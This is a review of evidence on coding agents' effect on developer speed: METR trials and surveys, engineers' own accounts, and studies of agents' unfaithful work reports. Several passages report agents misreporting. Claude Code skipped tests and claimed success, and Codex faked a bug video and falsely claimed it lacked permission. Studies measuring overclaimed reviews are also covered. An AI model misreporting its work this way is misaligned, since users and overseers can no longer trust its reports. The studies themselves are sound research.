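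Two people are too few to show what hundreds of hours of practice would do. But the checks make it unlikely that a few more hours of training would have removed the slowdown. METR had already shown every developer how to prompt the agent, accept its changes and undo them, and had sent some of them tips during the trial.

### Can 16 developers show a slowdown?

The trial had only 16 developers, but it compared each developer's AI-allowed tasks with the same developer's other tasks. Differences in skill between people therefore matter less than if half the group had used AI and half had not. With 246 tasks, METR could detect a fairly large effect, though the confidence interval nearly reaches zero.

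Becker and colleagues tested whether the slowdown depended on how they measured it. For the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the screen recordings and 24% based on reported times. About 12% of tasks had not been through review by the end of the trial, so METR estimated the time spent on later changes. Even when it assumed an extra hour of changes for each unreviewed task in one group and none in the other, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. Developers who finished all the work they had agreed to do slowed down by 21%. Reviewers of the recordings found that developers had used AI against the rules in 3 of 54 tasks, too few to explain the result.

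The computer scientist Ben Recht objects in *Are developers finally out of a job* (2025) that one task can affect the next, which these checks don't address. Developers chose the order of their work, so they might have done AI-allowed tasks when tired, or learned something in one task that made another quicker. METR's equation doesn't account for such effects, and it assumes that AI changes everyone's time by the same percentage. Recht therefore doubts that the trial can give a precise estimate. Becker and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a bias from task order, although no developer reported choosing tasks that way.

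The objection casts more doubt on the exact figure of 19% than on the finding that developers overestimated their gains. The developers would have been right only if task order or some other bias had turned a 48-minute task into a 71-minute one. Recht agrees that people are far too optimistic about how much time the tools save.

A repeat of the trial with different developers and projects could also give a different result. A 2026 reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, tried to estimate how different. A single trial can't show how much results vary between trials, so the reanalysis based its estimate of that variation mostly on collections of medical and economic experiments. It put the probability that AI slows developers down on average at 66 to 79%, depending on the assumptions. It also estimated that repeated trials could find developers taking anywhere from 55% less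 time to 193% more with AI, even if the tools didn't improve.

That range depends heavily on whether trials of coding tools vary as much as trials of medicines or economic policies, and nobody knows whether they do. It is still a good reason not to treat the 19% slowdown as a general property of early-2025 AI. The finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is less affected, because their beliefs and the measurements concerned the same people and the same work.

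### How unusual was the setting?

The trial's conditions favoured the humans. The developers knew their code unusually well, their projects had strict standards, and most of the tasks were short. Someone starting a small project or working in an unfamiliar codebase would have less of a knowledge advantage over the AI. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large speedups in such cases.

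Other trials found speedups. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, asked 96 Google engineers to do the same complex task and found that those with AI features took about 21% less time, though with a wide margin of error. In an earlier trial that Becker and colleagues discuss, developers using AI built a simple web server 56% faster. That task was very different from ordinary maintenance, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs. The trials differed in their tools, people and tasks, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

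METR's method was also better suited to supervising one agent closely than to leaving agents to work in the background. Developers recorded their screens and tracked their time on each task, and Burckhardt says this kept them in "supervision mode", watching the agent when they could have been doing something else. Burckhardt later switched to Claude Code and let it work in the background. Denicola also thought running several agents at once was more promising than watching one. The trial didn't forbid developers from working on several tasks at a time, and some occasionally did, but it measured time per task and provides little evidence about people who manage several agents.

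Hourly pay is a less convincing objection. It gave developers no financial reason to hurry, but they earned the same rate with and without AI. METR decided against paying per task because that might have encouraged people to split up their work or lower their standards.

### Early-2025 tools

The result applies to tools from early 2025. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March, before Anthropic released Claude 4. The models in the trial were close to the best available at the time, but they soon became obsolete. Denicola tried the Claude Code preview once but gave up because of a networking problem on Windows.

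There were already signs that the result might not last. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change to these projects without help, but left out tests and documentation or broke style rules. By July 2025 the LessWrong developer found newer models so much better that a slowdown was hard to believe, though the trial had shown that such impressions can be wrong. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but could not measure by how much in its later trial because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

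## The repeat trial and the 2026 survey of self-reported gains

METR's first trial found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. In August 2025 it began a second trial to find out whether newer tools had changed that result. The raw figures pointed to a speedup, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) warned in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data could not reliably show how large it was. METR also asked 349 technical workers to estimate their own gains, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast.

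### Results of the second trial

METR used largely the same method as before, randomly deciding which tasks developers could use AI for. Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The developers had a median of ten years' experience and supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories.

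METR (2026) reports separate results for returning and new developers. The last column of the table applies each result to a task that would take 60 minutes without AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Length of a 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 71 minutes |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 49 minutes |
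| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 58 minutes |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so these figures alone can't establish that AI made either group faster. The swing among returning developers is large, but six of the original 16 are missing from the second trial, and those who came back may not be typical. The new recruits gained less, which is odd because one would expect an agent to help most on small, young projects, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

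METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the trial suggests that recent models cause "material acceleration". In its full account of the trial, METR is more cautious and calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much AI's effect had changed since early 2025. METR believed the speedup had grown partly because of conversations with participants, and the first trial showed how unreliable participants' impressions can be.

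### Missing developers and withheld tasks

Some developers wouldn't join the second trial because it required them to do about half their tasks without AI. One participant in the first trial wanted to help but told METR, "I really like using AI!" Another developer compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The trial therefore lacked many of the people who expected the most from AI.

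Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they had left tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, because the random assignment might rule out AI.

This can hide a gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight would each take an hour by hand and 57 minutes with AI. The other two would each take six hours by hand and 72 minutes with AI, so the developer keeps them out of the trial.

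| | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks in the trial | 8 hours | 7.6 hours | 5% less |
| Two withheld tasks | 12 hours | 2.4 hours | 80% less |
| All ten tasks | 20 hours | 10 hours | 50% less |

AI would halve the time the developer's whole workload takes, but even a perfectly run trial would measure a saving of only 5%. METR's equation averages percentage changes across tasks instead of adding up hours, so it would give a saving of about 30% for all ten tasks, which is still six times the trial's result.

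Unfinished tasks may have had a similar effect. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the tasks they did finish would make work without AI look quicker than it was.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes that people and tasks were missing from the trial mainly because developers expected more of AI, but that lower pay probably contributed. At $50 an hour, a developer may refuse tedious work even if AI would save little time on it.

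Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording their time. If a developer starts an agent, spends 40 minutes on an unrelated task and then takes 10 minutes to check the result, the recorded time could be 10 minutes or 50, depending on whether the developer counts the wait. This was less of a problem in the first trial because most developers watched a single agent.

Comparing times with and without AI could also exaggerate its benefit over how people used to work, because people who have worked with agents for a year may be out of practice without them. *Cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 and now takes them 20. Such comparisons also miss differences in the work itself. Developers in the second trial reported that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote,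 could depend on whether they had AI.

METR thinks its estimates are probably lower than the true speedup. It also says the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error. But the missing developers include the heaviest users of agents, whose results would be the most informative about how the tools are progressing.

### Variation between tasks and developers

The tasks that developers withheld from the trial hide a speedup only if developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis of the trial's public data, partly tests whether they can. It estimated that tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% for tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, compared with 5% for other tasks.

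Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up most. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, and gives no margins of error, so the true difference may be smaller. The effect also varied between developers. In a model that allowed for this variation, the developer who benefited most took 25% less time with AI.

TFD then made a rough allowance for the missing data, assuming that half the tasks and half the developers are missing. The calculation treats the missing developers like the one who gained most, and gives the missing tasks the extra benefit seen where developers expected to save an hour. The overall reduction is about 20%. TFD chose these values to favour AI and doesn't offer the result as a best guess. Even so, the result could be too low, because the calculation assumes that the missing tasks resemble the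 ones developers submitted, and a job that takes two hours instead of 20 is far outside that range.

### What 349 technical workers reported

A survey can reach people who would refuse to work without AI. METR's respondents, who answered between February and April 2026, included 129 academics and doctoral students, the largest group, along with 87 software engineers, 71 other researchers and 48 founders or managers. On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months.

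METR asked about speed and value separately. Speed concerns how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. Value concerns how much more useful the person's work had become to them, their team or their managers. METR asked about it in three ways:

- How many months would it have taken to deliver work as valuable as last month's without AI?
- How many copies of the respondent, all without AI, would the team need as a replacement?
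- What fraction of the value would remain without AI?

The median self-reported gain ranged from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question, partly because of the wording. Someone who would have needed two months to do last month's work without AI should also say that a month without AI would have produced half the value, but answers to the two questions differed noticeably.

For one of the value questions, respondents also gave estimates for a year earlier and a year later. The median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. These figures show that respondents felt the tools were improving quickly, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly, because the same people gave all three answers in one sitting, recalling the first and guessing the last. METR wants to survey the same participants again, which would let it compare their forecasts with what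 they report later.

The figure for March 2025 is especially doubtful because it is close to what developers in the first trial believed about their speed in the same period, when METR found that they were slower. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

### Why speed and value differ

When AI makes some tasks faster, people do more of them, so an estimate of the overall gain depends on whether it is based on the tasks people did before or the ones they do now. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests.

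Without AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five, so the engineer completes 4 documents and an average of 0.8 pull requests a day. AI cuts a pull request to one hour and doesn't affect documents. The engineer still divides the day equally and now finishes four of each. There are three ways to calculate the gain:

| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks | 8 hours before, 4.8 hours now | 1.67 times |
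| Value of a day's work | √(4 × 0.8) before, √(4 × 4) now | 2.24 times |
| Speed on the new tasks | 24 hours before, 8 hours now | 3 times |

The value calculation assumes that a day's work is worth √(documents × pull requests), so the work has no value unless the engineer produces some of both. The engineer could truthfully say that today's work would have taken three times as long without AI, although the work is only 2.24 times as valuable. The survey's medians show a similar gap, but METR chose the numbers in this example only to illustrate the idea.

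The general rule is:

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

The gain on old tasks is too low because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The gain on new tasks is too high because it values all the extra work at the time it would have taken without AI, even if nobody would have spent that long on it. Economists use the same reasoning to measure the cost of living when shoppers switch to goods that have become cheaper.

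*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives the rule from a model of a person who has a fixed amount of time and chooses tasks to produce the most value. METR notes that the rule also requires people to know how much AI helps with each task. Developers in the first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, and such mistakes could reverse the order.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for low-value work that someone does only because AI has made it quick. For example, an academic might spend four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI saves no time on anything else, the week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without it (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), though the academic's research may be hardly any further along.

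Records of real sessions suggest that such work can be a large share of what people do with agents. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), Amy Deng collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR staff members produced in January 2026. She used GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. She then compared this estimate with the time each person spent, which she measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed a message.

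The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times, depending on the person. Deng regards these as rough upper limits on the real gains. In a check of eight pull requests, one staff member judged that about three and a half were work they wouldn't have done without AI, and these accounted for 47% of the estimated time. GPT-5 also tended to predict longer times than people did. Several staff members estimated their own savings on particular days, and all of their estimates were lower than those from the transcripts.

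The person with the highest estimate averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may explain part of the large saving, but some of the extra work may have been less valuable. Deng concludes that trials in which people do one task at a time could underestimate what agents make possible.

### Checks on the survey answers

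METR looked closely at the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described agent work that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do. One respondent did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

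This review is weak evidence about the median respondent, because extreme answers are the most likely to be wrong. It also depended on METR's judgement of what is valuable, and some useful work may not be public.

METR's employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. They may be more realistic because they know about the first trial, or they may give its result too much weight. They may also do different work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans slightly towards the first explanation, but nobody has measured these employees' actual gains, so it's unclear whether their estimates were more accurate.

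Another check was to ask respondents how much of a month's salary they would give up to keep using AI for that month. The median answer was 29%. This suggests that they value the tools highly, but some offered more than their entire estimated pay. An employee's offer is also a poor measure of the value of the work, since much of that value goes to the employer.

The second trial's results of 18% and 4% less time are equivalent to working about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast, far below the survey's median of three times. Part of the difference probably comes from who took part. The trial lost enthusiastic users of AI, while the survey may have attracted them, since few of the people METR emailed replied. Survey respondents could also count tasks they took on because of AI, whereas trial participants had to choose their tasks before knowing whether they could use it. The true speedup for ordinary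 programming in early 2026 probably lay between these estimates, but there isn't enough evidence in the two studies to narrow the range much further.

### New designs since May 2026

After the second trial, METR considered shorter experiments with better pay, and experiments that assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. All-or-nothing assignment would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (2026), software consultant James Shore adapts the design of METR's first trial for companies, but says that most would probably compromise by comparing heavy use of expensive AI with light use of cheap AI. Shore also warns that even a well-measured speedup doesn't show whether the software was worth building.

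For its next large productivity study, METR looked at a single company, Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team examined the company's performance data, computing resources, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimated Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

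The estimate is about the progress of a whole company's models, so it doesn't show how much faster an individual programmer works. It is also hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

In November, METR tested a design in which nobody has to work without AI. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked every participant to make the same model-training script run faster. They randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and allowed eight hours of active human time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

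Giving everyone the same job prevents people from withholding the tasks where AI helps most, and counting only active human time avoids having to decide how to count waiting. But this was a pilot on one research task with an easily measured goal, so the gain could be quite different for routine maintenance. The pilot also compared one model with another, so it can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

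## Engineers' accounts of agents on their own codebases, late 2025 to autumn 2026

METR's trials and surveys estimate how much time agents save but give few details of individual jobs. Engineers who write about their own projects describe what they asked for, what the agent produced and what they had to repair. By the end of 2025, several of them were letting agents write most of their code, and checking it had become a large part of their work.

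### A month of work on a live website

One of the fullest accounts comes from a professional programmer of more than 15 years who founded a website with technical tutorials and virtual machines for readers to practise on. In January 2026 the site's code grew from about 100,000 lines to about 150,000, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, wrote most of the new code. The founder proofread the changes and usually ran one agent at a time, partly because two would have interfered with each other in the same test environment.

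The site stores copies of users' virtual disks with Cloudflare, through an interface that imitates Amazon's S3 storage service. The founder wanted the option of storing them with Google, which also offers an S3-compatible interface. The job looked easy because it seemed to require little more than a new address and new access keys, and Claude Code could check its work against a thorough test suite.

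Claude Code gave up after half an hour. The site sends an encryption key with each storage request, but Google uses a different name for that key than Amazon does, and Amazon's software library provides no way to change it. Claude Code had also tried switching to an older version of the library without asking.

The founder then suggested a small custom interface with separate code behind it for each provider. Claude Code reorganised the existing code almost instantly and without mistakes, but after another half hour it still hadn't produced working code for Google because it couldn't work out how to sign the requests. Codex failed at the same step. ChatGPT answered that Google's service didn't support this kind of encryption.

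The next day the founder asked for a Google version without the encryption, and Claude Code quickly wrote one that passed most of the tests. The founder then asked it to add the encryption, which took only a few small changes. Claude Code probably succeeded because it did the signing first and the encryption second, whereas the agents had been attempting both at once. The founder had never used Google's service and so could not easily tell that the job was possible. The founder thinks an engineer who knew the service could have finished in under an hour with an agent's help.

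The second job was a profile page for the site's authors. The public page took a couple of prompts and about 30 minutes. The private dashboard where authors edit their details was much harder. The founder gave Claude Code precise requirements but no instructions about the code, and it produced about 2,000 lines that worked but had around a dozen serious flaws. It missed about a fifth of the places that used an old data field and left a security hole by accepting web links that could run code in a visitor's browser.

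The founder had explicitly required each author's nickname to be unique. Existing records had empty names, which would have broken the database change that enforced this rule. Claude Code skipped the relevant tests and claimed success in its final message.

The founder listed all the flaws in a single prompt of 500 to 750 words and let the agent try again, but it fixed almost none of them properly. The founder then discarded the whole change and told Claude Code exactly what to do about each problem, one at a time, and this time it did very well.

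A redesign of the site's main page went the same way. The founder wanted a row of tabs to stay at the top of the screen while the rest of the page scrolled, but the same piece of code handled the filters and the list below them. Claude Code tried two ways of separating them, and neither worked. It finished the change in minutes once the founder named the right technique, a "composable", which lets separate parts of a page in the Vue framework share data.

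The last job was a new layout for the site's catalogue pages. Claude Code failed when given the whole job, so the founder divided it into four steps. Claude Code completed two, partly completed another and couldn't make the search bar stay in place on phones. It also removed one of the three collections from the page because the server didn't seem to support it, although the founder wanted the server extended. The first catalogue took a day. Claude Code then converted five others in half an hour by copying the pattern.

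| Job | Time with agents | Founder's estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Google storage | about 1 day | 1 week |
| Author page and dashboard | 2 days | at least 1 week |
| Five further catalogue pages | 30 minutes | 1 day |

Assuming a week of five eight-hour days, these estimates amount to speedups of about 5, 2.5 and 16 times. The founder says agents make work 10 to 100 times faster when the engineer already knows exactly what to do, but of these three jobs only the catalogue copies fit that description. The estimates are also self-reported, and self-reported speedups proved unreliable in METR's first trial.

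### Two weeks on a program for analysing code

In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a University of Alberta researcher describes using the same model, Opus 4.5, to write a Python program that analyses code in a special-purpose language. The researcher worked with Claude Code and occasionally Codex for at least 15 hours a day.

The researcher's main complaint is that Claude Code worked in "close the issue" mode, making the smallest change that passed the current tests. The program had to tell whether a word in the code was a variable, a theorem or a definition. Claude Code tried to do this with regular expressions, which match patterns of characters, so they can find a name but can't reliably show what it refers to. When they failed, it added rules of thumb, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable.

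The researcher told the agent to remove all the regular expressions, but it left some in place and reported that they were gone. Sometimes it identified the root cause of a bug, stated that fixing it would be a lot of work, and patched the symptom instead. Once the researcher outlined a better design, the agent could implement it efficiently.

Claude Code also tried out many test cases while working but didn't save them, so they couldn't catch the same bugs if they came back. It often failed to rerun earlier cases after a fix. The researcher had written detailed specifications in CLAUDE.md files but had to keep reminding the agent to consult them.

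Agents were much better at tracking down errors when the researcher could say roughly where to look. Claude Code would make about 100 tool calls to compare an input and output that were each hundreds of lines long, which the researcher would never have done by hand. This worked for about five input-output pairs per conversation. With more, Claude Code soon stopped inspecting them individually and wrote a crude comparison script, while Codex wrote that it was running out of time even when plenty of its context window was free.

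The researcher thinks the project would have taken about a month without agents, so the estimated speedup is roughly twofold. The website's founder reported a larger speedup for each of the three jobs in the table. The difference may be because the researcher's project was unusual and needed more original design, but the two people may also have judged their time differently.

### A fabricated bug and the case for automated testing

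Dan Luu's experience shows why even evidence from an agent needs checking. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 to find the commit that had introduced a user interface bug, giving it two dates between which the bug must have appeared. Codex first named a commit from outside that period, then one or two others that were obviously wrong, and then a plausible one. When Luu asked for proof, Codex replied that it had written a test and confirmed the result.

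Luu asked for a video of the bug in the project's normal browser environment. Codex replied that it lacked permission, which was untrue, and offered a video made with Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers automatically. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu was still suspicious and tried both versions by hand. Codex had faked the bug in the video by building an artificial environment that produced the expected failure.

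The next commit Codex named was the right one, and Luu considers the exercise a huge time saver. Checking a suspected commit takes much less work than finding it in a long history, so an agent can be useful for this kind of search even when several of its answers are wrong, provided the user can check them independently.

Luu has since built a pipeline at work that turns customers' support tickets into pull requests. An agent looks for a bug that matches the symptoms in the ticket and proposes a fix, and a person reviews the code. Luu reports no known false positives so far, although colleagues have disagreed about the right fix or whether some behaviour was a bug. Tickets often contain too little information to confirm that the fix solves that customer's problem. The account is good evidence that the proposed fixes were worthwhile, but it does not show how many problems the pipeline can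 solve, because Luu gives no count of tickets or of bugs the pipeline missed.

Although people review these fixes, Luu has more confidence in heavy automated testing than in code review. Luu formed this view during ten years at Centaur, a hardware company that did no code review by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. Centaur generated its tests at random, a method often called fuzzing. A fuzzer produces many unusual inputs and checks whether the results break a rule that should always hold. When Luu left in 2013, Centaur had about 1,000 machines generating and running tests for around 20 designers and 20 test engineers.

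Luu argues that, thanks to language models, this kind of testing now takes much less effort for ordinary software. Luu has also seen a process with heavy testing and no review produce better quality than any process that relied on review. Others who tried Luu's approach found bugs immediately. Dennis Snell and Jon Surrell found them in their own code, in the three main web browsers and in the HTML specification. These results show that the method finds bugs other checks missed, but not that a team can safely stop reviewing code. Luu leaves open whether stopping is worthwhile today.

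A few teams have stopped routinely reviewing the code their agents write. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, describes a "software factory" in which agents work from specifications and test scenarios and no human reads the code. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard reports rarely reviewing the code of a shell-command parser that has been in production for months, but warns that most projects lack the properties that make this possible. A parser is an easier case than most because it does one narrow job. The security hole in the author dashboard, however, was in code that worked, and the founder found it by reading the code.

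### False reports of completion

The skipped nickname tests, the leftover regular expressions and the fake video all involved both faulty work and a false report, but the two problems can occur separately. An agent can fail and report the failure accurately, so the user knows there is more to do. It can also do most of a job well but report that it did all of it. The user may then release the work, or start another agent on the assumption that the first part is finished.

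Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and two or more in 100 of those. Some of the unsupported claims may have turned out to be true.

Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims by agents that users had challenged and the agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent had to update a pull request from an outside contributor. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the main project instead of the contributor's copy, so the pull request was unchanged. Another agent tested a plug-in with a simulated service and reported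 that it should start normally. The plug-in froze as soon as the user tried it with the real service.

In both cases the tests had passed, but the reports were wrong because the tests covered less than the claims did. A user who asks only whether the tests pass will miss this kind of error.

After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of agent time. The median agent time was 5.6 minutes, and a few much longer cases raised the average. These times exclude the user's own reading and thinking, and false claims that nobody noticed could have wasted more time.

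Real sessions vary too much for a fair comparison of models. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same five review jobs, such as checking a billing service for security problems, and asked them to report how much they had covered. All the files fitted in each model's context window. A file counted as opened if the agent saw one line unique to that file, so an agent could get full credit without reading every file in full.

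Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap in its report. The table shows the results for six of the models, each with 100 runs.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
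| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

The more thorough models did not always report their work more honestly. Fable 5 opened every file more often than any other model, but when it didn't, it falsely claimed a full review about three times in four. GPT-5.6 Sol was also among the more thorough models, but it admitted a gap in only 3 of its 59 incomplete runs. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

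An agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, checked the agents' final reports against the records. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. But an agent that correctly reports failure can still be wrong about the reason, as the website's founder discovered when Claude Code and ChatGPT both said the storage job was impossible.

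Training may be part of the cause. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, suggest that training rewards correct code and finished-looking work, while honest reporting is harder to measure and so harder to reward. In 20,574 sessions, they found inaccurate reports in 23% of the episodes where a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work.

Between February 2025 and April 2026 such episodes became less frequent overall, but the share involving inaccurate reports rose while the share involving faulty code fell. The rise was not statistically significant within command-line sessions or code-editor sessions taken separately. Command-line sessions had a higher share of inaccurate reports and became more common in the data over time, so the change in tools may account for some of the trend. Because the number of false reports per session could even have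 fallen, these shares do not show that agents improved faster at programming than at reporting honestly.

OpenAI found a related problem in the GPT-6.2 models it released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays its finding that they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles, such as a missing file that stopped part of the job, when they reported their work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, but someone who runs the same model in another harness may not get that protection.

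A second model can also check the first one's report. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and work records and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them. When they also gave it a procedure based on the kinds of errors they had seen, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The procedure needs a full record of the agent's work.

### Why opinions changed around December 2025

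Several well-known programmers became much more positive about agents at the end of 2025. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, had called the excitement about agents exaggerated. By late January, he wrote that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence around December 2025". *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* reports that Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and had agents generate about 80% of it in December. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also described a sudden improvement since December, though he has an interest in promoting such tools.

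James Russo, an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen, dates the change in his own work to the same period. In *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever* (2026), he attributes it to Claude Code with Opus 4.5. Cursor's agent could already search a codebase and run commands, but the new agent could work longer without help, which Russo credits to both the model and the harness.

The website's founder and the Alberta researcher also used Opus 4.5, and their accounts show the limits of the improvement. The founder produced more code than they could have imagined in mid-2025, but still had to make the main design decisions and find the security hole. The founder had worried for months about being replaced by agents, but stopped worrying after using them heavily. Both accounts are compatible with Karpathy's, because an agent that generates 80% of the code may still need an experienced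 person to decide what the code should do and judge whether it is right.

None of these people measured the change, and they may have influenced one another. METR's survey doesn't show when the change happened either, because the rise its respondents reported between March 2025 and March 2026 would fit a jump in December or steady progress all year.

By February 2026 some engineers were choosing different agents for different stages of a job. *Coding Agents in Feb 2026* (calv.info, 2026) recommends Claude Code for planning and explaining code, and Codex for writing it. It reports that Claude Opus sometimes built parts of a web page that passed their tests but did not add them to the page. Codex made fewer such mistakes but was slower. The author had helped launch Codex's web version and was working on small, new codebases, so the comparison may not apply to large, old ones.

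### Views from August to November 2026

By August 2026 Russo no longer wrote code by hand and rarely opened a code file. He usually had five to ten sessions open, some for coding and others for documents, data analysis or strategy. He gave the agent the background to a problem, agreed a plan with it and divided the work into pull requests small enough to review. The agent wrote the code and ran the tests, and Russo then read the changes as he would a colleague's.

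This depends on a lot of preparation. Russo has set up instruction files, access to the company's data and ways for agents to check their own work, including browser tests and trial runs. In March he turned on Claude Code's automatic approval instead of approving each action himself. He believes the best models can approach the work of a senior engineer on a limited, clearly described task. They are still bad at recognising when old code needs reorganising before anyone adds to it.

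Lynch, writing in October, is much less satisfied, mostly because of the harness. When he added password-protected links to a file-sharing program, a change of about 1,500 lines, OpenCode divided the work into ten subtasks and did them one after another, although many could have run at the same time. Claude Code can use several agents at once, but Lynch often sees it wait minutes for tests to finish before it starts on the commit message. Neither passes routine work to a cheaper model unless he arranges it. He has also stopped reading many of the plans agents write, because they list scattered technical details without explaining the overall approach.

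These complaints are more about wasted time and money than wrong code. In February 2025, by contrast, Lynch's first agent often froze and declared tasks finished when it had barely begun. Other accounts partly contradict his view that models have improved while harnesses have stayed bad. Russo credits both models and harnesses, and calv.info is almost entirely positive about Claude Code's harness. Russo also skips most planning documents, but he reads and corrects the agent's summary of the plan.

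Better models can bring new frustrations. In late November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most user feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative. The model could solve extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted. In January, the website's founder had been specifying what was wanted by breaking requests into exact instructions.

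### How typical these engineers are

People who write long posts about coding agents may not work like other engineers. For comparison, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. All had at least three years of professional experience.

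Huang and colleagues found that experienced developers generally didn't "vibe code", or accept what an agent produces without reading it carefully. Nine of the 13 they observed were working in an area they knew well and reviewed every change the agent made. Three others were working in an unfamiliar area and let the agent lead, but watched its decisions and tested the results. Survey respondents said they modified the agent's code about half the time. They still enjoyed the work, rating their enjoyment 5.1 out of 6 compared with programming without agents.

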